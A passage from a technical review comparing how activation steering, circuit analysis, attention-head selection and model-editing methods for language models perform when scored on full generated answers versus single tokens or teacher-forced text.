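When an answer reached 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096 and removed the whole triplet if any of its three answers still hadn't finished. This removed 12 triplets and left 276, or 828 answers. All 12 failures came from Llama 3.1, seven of them among its 24 answers under negative refusal steering and five among its 24 under positive hallucination steering. A forced-choice test can't detect this failure to stop because it ends at the first token.

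The exclusions make the interventions look better than they would in use, where an endless answer is a failure. But they can't explain why negative steering did not reduce hallucination. Even if the five missing triplets had all scored 0 under negative steering and 4 without steering, the two averages would only have been equal, at about 1.97. The exclusions could matter more for refusal, where the averages for positive and no steering differ by only 0.11.

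Raj used one judge and did not compare its scores with human scores. Small differences, such as the one of 0.11, could therefore reflect bias in the judge's scoring, but the sycophancy effect is probably too large for that bias to explain.

### Published vectors and three judges

Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors on written answers from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They collected 918 answers of up to 100 tokens, using multipliers of −2, 0 and 2. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score. The table's forced-choice figures are changes in the margin at a multiplier of 1.

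| Behaviour | Model | Change in forced-choice margin | Change in written score | 95% interval, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 | 1.66 to 3.82 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 | −0.65 to 1.24 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 | −0.96 to 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 | −0.04 to 1.13 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 | 1.00 to 2.55 |

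Across the two models, Gao and colleagues report effects on written answers of +1.60 for hallucination, +1.11 for sycophancy and −0.13 for refusal. The two hallucination figures in the table average about 1.5, but the discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion. The forced-choice and written results matched only for hallucination. The forced-choice test missed the sycophancy effect found in writing and suggested a strong refusal effect that did not appear there.

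To check the judges, two people scored 180 of the answers without knowing the model or the steering condition. When their scores differed by three points or more, which happened 17 times, one of the paper's authors decided the final score, also without this information. The median judge score correlated with the final human score at 0.927, about the same as the correlation between the two people's scores (0.930).

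The judges and the people could agree on individual scores but still disagree on steering effects, which are smaller differences between scores. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated the effects from the human scores too, for each combination of model, behaviour and non-zero multiplier. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the judges and the people agreed on whether the behaviour had increased or decreased. This supports the larger effects but leaves the sign of the small refusal effects uncertain.

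With a 100-token limit, the study would also miss endless answers like those from Llama 3.1 and any correction a model might make to a false claim after the cut-off.

### Comparing the three behaviours

**Sycophancy.** Positive steering increased sycophancy in written answers by about 12% of the scoring range in Raj's study and 11% in Gao and colleagues' study. Forced-choice tests were less sensitive, at least in Llama 2. Raj built one sycophancy vector from questions about language-processing research and another from political questions. In Llama 2 7B, positive steering with these vectors changed the two-option score on the same kind of question by only −0.012 and +0.030, respectively, and neither change was statistically clear. As with formality, a tendency too weak to change a one-letter answer may add up over a whole written answer.

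**Refusal.** Neither study found that positive steering made models refuse more in open-ended answers. Answer labels don't explain this, because the published refusal vector kept its forced-choice effect when Gao and colleagues swapped the answer letters. Llama 2 may have had little room to refuse more. The steering effect on GPT-5.1's refusal scores was zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, which suggests that steered and unsteered answers got the same scores throughout. This would happen if the model already refused nearly every request. Lack of room to refuse more is a less convincing explanation for Raj's result, because the unsteered average was 2.62 out of 4.

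Im and Li's difference of 0.40 between positive and negative steering fits this pattern. It is about 4% of their scoring range, compared with 6.5% in Raj's study. Im and Li built their vectors from written responses, so building a vector from letters can't be the only reason refusal is hard to increase.

The two studies appear to disagree about hallucination mainly because of one model, the 13B version of Llama 2. It produced nearly all of the effect that Gao and colleagues found, and Raj tested no model of that size. In the 7B version, the increase was 3% of the scoring range and compatible with zero, compared with about 5% for positive steering across Raj's four models. Both studies therefore found little effect in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the larger effect comes from the 13B model's size or its particular vector, because the studies included only one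 model of that size.

Other differences may have contributed. Raj built new vectors and limited their strength to protect performance on other tasks, while Gao and colleagues used the published vectors at a fixed multiplier with no such limit. Raj also allowed much longer answers, which give even an unsteered model more chances to make false claims. The two studies used different judges and scoring instructions. Gao and colleagues report only one effect per model and behaviour, so we can't tell whether steering in the opposite direction would also have increased hallucination, as it did for Raj.

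### Choosing layers for written answers

A method for choosing where to steer can transfer even if a particular vector does not. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tested whether researchers can choose a layer from the activations they already collected to build the vector. At each layer, they place the activations from examples with and without the behaviour on a line through the two group averages. The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the groups are compared with their spread:

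d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋) / 2].

If the two groups average 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Searching all 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 test runs for each model and behaviour, while steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15.

The study covered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For written answers, it built new vectors from text that each model wrote when instructed to show a behaviour or its opposite. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the shortcut recovered.

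| Test and source of the vector | Highest-d′ layer | Best of the top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Written answers, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Written answers, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Layer choice transferred well when the vector was averaged over the response. It transferred less reliably when the vector came from the last response token, and in Qwen the top three layers were still far from the best one for three behaviours. d′ is useful only for comparing layers with the same kind of vector. Activations from the last prompt token produced maximum d′ values of 15.6 to 29.3, compared with at most 6.9 for the response averages, but did not identify the best layer more reliably.

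A related method for checking individual answers did not transfer from multiple choice to written answers. After steering, the researchers ran the finished answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. They then correlated this with whether the answer showed the behaviour, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In multiple choice, the correlation was at least 0.92 for three behaviours in every model, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. For written answers, it varied widely between behaviours, models and kinds of vector. The multiple-choice check uses the activation at the answer letter, while the written-answer check uses one vector to represent the whole response.

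The same study shows that a steering vector can strongly increase hallucination in written answers when researchers build and tune it for that purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Raj tested letter-based vectors, the average hallucination score rose from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with Raj's result because the new vectors came from answers in which the model had followed instructions to invent facts, and the researchers used written answers to choose the vectors' layer and strength.

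Strong steering can also produce nonsense that a judge scores as the target behavior. With a multiplier of 10, Gemma repeated a phrase about making something "even better" until the answer was unreadable. GPT-4o-mini gave it 0 out of 2 for fluency but still gave it 3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. To limit the effect of such answers, the researchers considered only settings where more than 28 of 32 answers scored at least 1 for fluency. Raj excluded only answers that never ended, so some of the increase in hallucination under both directions could come from degraded text that a judge misclassified as invention.

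### From written answers back to forced choices

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) first compares steering methods on written answers, then on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, partly to check that the results do not depend on a judge. The paper's own method, SKOP, steers the queries that attention heads use to weight earlier tokens. It removes the parts of the steering vector most likely to draw attention away from important tokens. DISCO-Q also steers queries but leaves the vector unchanged, and Comm Steer changes the input to the attention layers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The score for written answers is higher when they are both truthful and informative.

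| Method | Written score | Two-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 72.0% |
| CAA | 76.8 | 81.5% |
| Comm Steer | 81.6 | 82.7% |
| DISCO-Q | 66.1 | 84.4% |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 84.2% |

All eight steering methods in the study improved both scores in this model. The rank correlation between the two scores across methods was about 0.43 in Llama and 0.46 in Gemma-9B. In both models, a researcher choosing by two-option accuracy would have picked DISCO-Q, but Comm Steer scored highest on written answers.

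Like Im and Li's study, this one compares methods for building steering vectors rather than testing the same vectors in both formats. For the two-option test, Luo and colleagues built new vectors from prompts that ended in answer letters and retuned the steering strength. Some of the change in the methods' ranking could therefore come from the new vectors or strengths instead of the answer format.

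The steering that produced the high written scores also reduced accuracy on maths problems. When Luo and colleagues chose the strength with the greatest steering effect, CAA lowered Llama's average accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% to 14.0%, while SKOP lowered it to 66.6%. In one example of ordinary query steering, the model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza when it did. Such an answer can be fluent and still show the target behaviour, so a fluency filter and a behaviour score could both miss the error.

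Steering can also become much less effective as the prompt gets longer, even when the requested behaviour is simple. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its whole answer in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a fact. With DISCO-Q, the model followed the format in 88.5% of answers when the text was about 1,000 tokens long, but in only 36.4% at 16,000 tokens. With SKOP, the rate fell from 84.6% to 71.6%.

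## Circuits and attention heads scored on whole responses

Circuit researchers claim that particular components carry out a task in the unaltered model. This is a stronger claim than that a steering vector can change an answer, because steering can work through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use. The evidence for circuits usually comes from scores on a single token, and researchers have only begun to test whether the same components account for longer answers.

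### Extending faithfulness beyond the first token

The standard measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate it from three margins:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted).

The prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", while a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". The margin is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose the full model's margin is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the margin is then 2.4, faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8.

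The score exceeds 1 if the circuit separates the two answers more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the margin falls below the corrupted one. In this example, a score of 0.5 would mean that the model gives the two verbs equal probability, and at 0.3 it would still give the wrong verb a higher probability.

A high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Circuits can also fail on new prompts even when the answers don't get longer. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit remained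 faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A circuit's failure on longer answers is therefore hard to interpret if the prompts have changed too.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) kept the prompts and circuits the same and changed only how much of the answer they scored. Their paper, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, examines ten tasks in five models. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affected the first answer token, and kept the top 2.5% of connections as the circuit. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on every task.

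For four tasks in Qwen3-8B, they also scored the complete answer. If x is the prompt, y the right answer and y′ the answer to the corrupted prompt, the sequence-level version of m is

m_seq = (1/|y|) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − (1/|y′|) Σₜ log P(y′ₜ | x, y′₁, …, y′ₜ₋₁),

where |y| and |y′| are the numbers of tokens. This is the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. It takes the place of the first-token margin, and the faithfulness formula stays the same.

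| Task | Complete answer | First token | Transfer between circuits with complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in words | twenty-seven | twenty | Little change |
| Writing a formula in words | two times twelve plus three | two | Similar, but the word-calculation circuit does worse |
| Writing words as a formula | 2 * 12 + 3 | 2 | Similar, but the word-calculation circuit does worse |
| Expression parsing | 2 * 5 | 2 | Most language circuits do worse |

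The word-calculation circuit had a faithfulness of 0.57 on writing formulas in words when scored on the first token. The drop on whole responses makes sense, because to begin "two times twelve plus three", a circuit only has to handle the first number, which calculation also requires. The rest of the answer requires the operators and the other numbers in order, which a calculation doesn't have to reproduce.

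Scoring complete answers changed the results for expression parsing the most. The task asks for the first term to calculate in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5", and first-token scoring checks only whether the model prefers "2" to "6". By this score, the circuits for subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and category names had a faithfulness of 0.31 to 0.35, more than half of the expression-parsing circuit's 0.57. All three did worse on complete answers. The sentence-parsing circuit, which had scored only 0.18 on the first token, did not. The rescoring therefore strengthened the paper's conclusion that language and arithmetic mostly use separate circuits.

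Kisako and colleagues suggest that a whole expression may be more demanding than its first number. The supplied tokens could also contribute, because if the supplied answer starts with "6", copying the prompt would give "+" next, which makes the wrong answer "6 * 2" improbable at its second token. A circuit can reproduce that drop only if it carries information about the operators, which the first-token score barely tests.

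These results show which circuits can replace one another, but not how much faithfulness a circuit loses on its own task under the sequence-level score. Kisako and colleagues divided each circuit's score on a task by the score of that task's own circuit, so every circuit scores exactly 1 on its own task on both measures. They also didn't use the sequence-level score to search for new circuits, so the circuits could not include a component that matters only from the second token on, perhaps one that tracks how much of the formula the model has already written.

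### Choosing attention heads with long responses

Sequence-level scores can also guide the search itself. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used them to find attention heads that control a property spread over many tokens, such as whether an answer is in verse. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), has five steps:

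1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?"
2. The model answers both prompts under greedy decoding, in up to 128 tokens, and the researchers store the answers.
3. They run the model on the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and score both stored answers.
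4. They do this for every head and every pair, rank the heads by their scores, and select the top few per cent.
5. They steer the selected heads together while the model writes new answers, which a judge model evaluates.

The score in the third step is

score(Z) = log P(verse answer | prose prompt, Z patched) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, Z patched),

where Z is the head. This is the margin between two whole responses. The formula doesn't subtract the margin without the patch, but that margin is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking.

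A second version of GCM estimates the scores with attribution patching, which is faster, and a third sets each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

### Sums and averages

Suppose patching a head adds 0.1 nats (natural-log units) to the log-probability of each of the 51 tokens in a stored poem and doesn't change the probability of the prose answer. The first-token score is 0.1, meaning the patch makes the opening token about 11% more probable. The sequence score is 51 × 0.1 = 5.1, meaning the patch makes the whole poem about 164 times as probable.

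Suppose another head adds 2 nats to the first token and has no effect on the rest. This head scores far higher than the other on the first token (2 against 0.1) but lower on the whole sequence (2 against 5.1). A researcher looking for heads that control a style would probably want the one with the small, persistent effect, which a first-token experiment could easily miss.

Because GCM adds up log-probabilities, pairs with longer responses have more influence on the ranking. A head that adds 0.1 per token would score 2 on a 20-token poem and 10 on a 100-token one. Differences in length within a pair can also be misleading. Suppose a patch slightly damages the model and lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, whatever the style. A 30-token poem loses 1.5 nats and a 100-token prose answer loses 5, so the margin moves 3.5 nats towards verse even though the patched head has nothing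 to do with verse.

The per-token average that Kisako and colleagues used avoids both problems. The persistent head scores 0.1 at any length, and the damaging patch doesn't change the margin. But averaging can understate the effect of a single decisive token. The head that added 2 nats to the opening would score only 0.04, even if that opening determined the style of everything after it.

### Stored responses and new text

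GCM scores responses that the model wrote itself, but this is still teacher forcing. The model wrote the poem when the prompt asked for verse. In the third step, the researchers feed the poem back after a prompt that asks for prose. The poem is off-policy under that prompt because the model would almost never have produced it there.

The score also measures only the probability of one particular poem. If the patch raises that poem's log-probability from −100 to −94.9, the model is 164 times as likely to write it but in practice still never will. The score doesn't show whether the model would write some other poem. From the second line on, it measures how well the model continues verse already in its context, so a head could rank highly because it helps to keep a poem going, without making the model more likely to start one.

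Only the fifth step, in which the steered model chooses every token, tests control over free-form text. A high score in the third step is a reason to try steering a head, and the score is more useful the better it predicts the result of the fifth step.

### Success rates in generated answers

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on Qwen-14B, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, with 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. The first was the switch from prose to verse. The second was to make the models refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as instructions to plant a flower and instructions to plant a bomb. The third was to make feedback on a haiku less sycophantic, using pairs in which the user says they love or hate the poem. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance. The judge's verdicts agreed with a human's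 87% of the time on average.

The researchers used two baselines. One selected heads at random, and the other used linear probes to select the heads whose activations best distinguished the two kinds of response. The table gives success rates for steering with average activation differences, as in CAA. Each figure is an average over the three models and 120 settings, which combine 12 shares of heads with 10 steering strengths.

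| How the heads were chosen | Refusal | Less sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCM, activation patching | 42% | 76% | 36% |
| GCM, attribution patching | 40% | 76% | 37% |
| GCM, heads set to zero | 29% | 69% | 26% |
| Linear probes | 31% | 67% | 15% |
| Random choice | 22% | 59% | 14% |

Many of the 120 settings were much too weak or too strong, which lowers all the averages. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal in SOLAR.

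Across the study's three steering methods, the average was 40% for both kinds of patching, 34% for probes, 27% for random heads and 26% for heads chosen by setting them to zero. But probes did better than activation patching when the researchers overwrote the heads' outputs with the average from the verse prompts. Heads chosen by probes then produced verse 45% of the time in Qwen and 33% in SOLAR, compared with 20% and 13% for heads chosen by activation patching.

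The 80% figure is biased upward because the researchers used the same 50 pairs to choose the heads, build the vectors and measure success. On new datasets, success was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model. For sycophancy, it was 10–30%. The haiku task was unusually easy, since steering a random 3% of the heads could achieve 100% success. Its paired prompts differed only in "love" and "hate", so the vector may have captured the user's attitude to the poem more than the model's tendency to agree.

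Selecting heads was not always necessary either. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered every head in Qwen at the lowest strength, they succeeded on 94–100% of the original prompts in all three tasks.

The results show that scores on stored responses can find heads that control new text. None of the baselines selected heads by their effect on the first token, so the results don't establish that these heads are better than those single-token scores would find. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave open whether the two approaches would identify the same parts of the model.

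Other work suggests that a single-token score can sometimes be enough. *COMPASS* (2026) selected heads by their effect on the next token's logits, and steering them improved three models' accuracy on short-answer maths benchmarks. Steering the heads from which a probe could best predict correctness helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy, as on MATH-500, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.8% to 23.6%.

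A model may need certain attention heads to answer in one token but not when it can write out its reasoning first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, found that setting three heads of Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a matching task to chance. With the same heads zeroed, the model was 100% accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The claim that these heads carry out the task would therefore hold only for direct answers.

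### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can use rhyming couplets to test whether changing an activation at one point changes a word several tokens later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them complete the second. They tested whether information about the coming rhyme is already present at the line break, and whether the model uses it from there.

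They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. On ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme result didn't come from a general ability to predict tokens that far ahead.

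Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" instead of "fright". The prompts included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the model generated the rest, including the rhyme. A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with the substituted word, as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives success rates for patching all layers at one position, based on 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts.

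| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position. The other models used the last word of the first line as they wrote.

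Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time placed the change around layer 30. There, patches at the last word lost most of their effect, while patches at the line break became effective and peaked at 63% in layer 33. The 95% interval is wide (48–78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts, but it is far from zero. Steering vectors built from many more prompts gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

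The information reached the line break mainly through five attention heads. Replacing the output of any one of them, or of the three that attended most to the last word, had no measurable effect on the sampled rhymes. Replacing all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test that isolated the path from the last word through these heads, the rate was 57%, or about 90% of the highest rate from patching the whole residual stream at one layer. Replacing the outputs of five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

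The failed single-head patches illustrate a weakness of searching with generated text. Each head may shift the probabilities too little to change the word the model writes, so a search that tests heads one at a time can miss them all. The log-probability score in GCM might have picked up these small contributions. It therefore makes sense to search with a sensitive score on stored text, then test the selected heads together on generated text.

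Like Gemma-3-27B, Gemma 2 9B has a usable plan at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering there changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone can't explain these results, because Gemma-3-12B is larger than Gemma 2 9B but showed no effect in Ma and Rui's experiment.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports some success in Qwen3, where Ma and Rui found almost no effect at the line break. Steering features that represent the rhyme at the end of the first line made models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time; they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. The two results are compatible if the steering worked mainly through the last word, where patches also redirected the rhyme in Qwen3 models of this size.

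## Edited facts: supplied tokens compared with the model's own

Unlike patching and steering, which last only while the researcher applies them, model editing changes the weights themselves, usually to replace one fact with another. It matters for interpretability because researchers have often chosen which weights to change by first locating the fact inside the model, then treated a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place.

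Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both a way to locate facts, causal tracing, and a way to edit them, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Causal tracing starts with a prompt like "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one position and layer, often together with its neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

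tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject).

On average, the largest effects were in feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers, at the subject's last token. ROME treats a weight matrix W in such a block as a memory that returns a value for each key. If k is the subject's activation on entering the matrix and m is an output that would make the model give the new answer, ROME looks for a change Δ such that

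(W + Δ)k = m,

while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

Causal tracing scores one answer after a short prompt. Similarly, the usual tests of model edits use only the next few tokens, as *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) points out.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

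Hase and colleagues tested the connection fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They then used ROME at different layers to replace each fact with a false one, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Their main score was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before).

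If edits work best where the model stores a fact, the edit score should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may partly explain this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar for reworded prompts and for other editing methods. Even when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the true answer despite a noised subject, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

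They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. On this view, the tracing results may be correct, but a successful edit doesn't confirm them.

The correlation across layers between tracing and edit success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Tracing can also place the same fact at different layers depending on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of".

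In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately at each of 160 locations to teach it 1,000 facts. Edits at nearly every location succeeded almost perfectly, so success at any one location is weak evidence that the model originally stored the facts there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, and it depended on the answer format. They used linear probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Steering these heads with average activation differences made written answers more truthful than steering random heads did. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were as effective even when edited alone. The selected heads kept a slight advantage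 only on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers.

### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models give the new answer in ordinary question answering. They compared six methods in Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The methods were MEMIT; a refined version of ROME; FT-M, which fine-tunes one part of the model; MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes; and GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in a separate memory. They could not run MEND on Llama 3.

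The researchers used two established datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and built a third, QAEdit, from 19,249 ordinary factual questions. On QAEdit, they edited only answers that the model had got wrong. They applied each edit separately to the original model.

The usual test of an edited fact gives the model a bare question and supplies the target answer's tokens at each step. It stops at the target's length and counts the share of matching tokens. The more realistic test adds an instruction to answer the question and lets the model write until it produces a stopping mark, such as a full stop or line break. A judge model then checks whether the answer is correct. Average success fell from about 96% on each dataset in the usual test to 43.8% on ZsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit in the more realistic one.

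The headline figure of 38.5% is the average across six methods for Llama 2 on QAEdit, compared with 96.8% in the usual test. GRACE and WISE account for much of the fall, scoring 1.2% and 21.6% in the realistic test. The other four methods averaged 52%, still far below the usual test's result.

### Separating the causes

Yang, Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

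| Test | ROME, bare question | ROME, with instruction | FT-M, bare question | FT-M, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tokens, target length, token matching | 0.985 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.937 |
| Model's own tokens | 0.967 | 0.851 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 0.954 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.751 |
| Natural ending instead of target length | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.202 | 0.528 |

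Replacing teacher forcing with the model's own tokens lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points with a bare question and 7.9 points with the instruction. The study's use of greedy decoding helps explain the size of these drops. Under greedy decoding, if the model predicts every target token correctly when given the ones before it, it will also write the whole target by itself, because its context is the same at each step. Teacher forcing can therefore raise the score only for answers that contain a mistake, by giving credit for correct tokens after it.

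For example, the target answer to a QAEdit question about whom Grete Stern married is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose each name is one token and the edited model's first prediction is "Hans". Teacher forcing replaces "Hans" with "Horacio", after which the model may well predict "Coppola" and score one half for getting one of the two tokens right. If the model instead continues from "Hans", it might produce another surname and score zero.

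Most targets in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), so errors have little room to build up as exposure-bias theory describes. Supplied text can hide more failures to learn when the edit is a whole passage. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the passage can make a new fact look like a plausible continuation even if the model hasn't learned it. Without the passage, edited models struggle to recall its facts, especially the later ones.

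Letting the answer end naturally had a much larger effect, accounting for about 94% of ROME's total loss with a bare question and 61% with the instruction. These shares could differ if the researchers made the changes in another order, but with a bare question the other two changes have too little effect to matter much.

The extra loss comes from what the model writes after the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the target, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The instruction helped the models stop, so ROME's final score is higher with it than without it.

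The judge is instructed to count a repeated answer as incorrect. That is reasonable when testing usefulness, but repetition is weak evidence that the edit missed the stored fact, since the model did retrieve the new answer. ROME aims to make the target tokens probable and does not train the model to stop after them. The comparison also doesn't separate damage caused by the edit from the model's ordinary tendency to keep writing after a bare question.

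Some newer tests still hide this problem. For example, *HoReN* (2026) lets the edited model choose its own tokens but stops it once the output is as long as the target.

### Measuring unintended changes

An edit should also leave other facts unchanged. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that teacher forcing makes this hard to measure. They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 ZsRE questions that researchers use to check for unintended changes. A judge found that the model's own answers agreed with the dataset's answers 33% of the time. When the model was instead supplied with the earlier tokens of each dataset answer, it predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on the questions where its own answer had agreed, and 37.6% on the rest. The two scores are probably so close because some tokens are easy to guess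 from earlier ones. For instance, "Institute of Technology" is likely after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was.

The researchers propose comparing the model's next-token distribution at the end of the question before and after editing. After 2,000 MEMIT edits at the usual setting, the teacher-forced score on ZsRE had risen slightly, from 38.5% to 43.4%, but the most probable next token was unchanged on only 43.6% of the questions.

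This measure is more sensitive to change, but it again covers only one position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss effects later in the text. It can also exaggerate later effects, because a model may reach the same answer from a different opening. Kim and No found this when they forced models to start maths solutions with unlikely words.

### Newer methods and longer series of edits

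Edits become less reliable as they accumulate. After 1,000 consecutive edits on QAEdit, FT-M averaged 40.5% in the realistic test, and the other methods averaged 9.3%.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026) report in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* that after a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 0.912 with supplied tokens and 0.604 when the model wrote its own. Their own method, GLIME, dropped less, from 0.937 to 0.830. They attribute such gaps to mistakes that affect later tokens, but they also changed the prompt, editing with unfinished sentences like "jazz was created in the country of" and testing written answers with questions in a chat format. On reworded questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.497 with supplied tokens and 0.514 without them, so the change of prompt may explain much of AlphaEdit's drop.

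An edit can also score higher when the model writes out its answer. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT's accuracy on one dataset was three times as high when GPT-J wrote 20 tokens as when scoring used its top predictions. A longer text gives the target answer more chances to appear, sometimes by accident.

Some newer methods do very well on short written answers. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had it answer 500 of the edited prompts under greedy decoding. They cut each answer at the first full stop or line break and required an exact match with the target, apart from small differences such as capitalization. LocFT-BF is the fine-tuning method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, and OVERTONE is another.

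| Method | Written answer correct | Correct on reworded prompt | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
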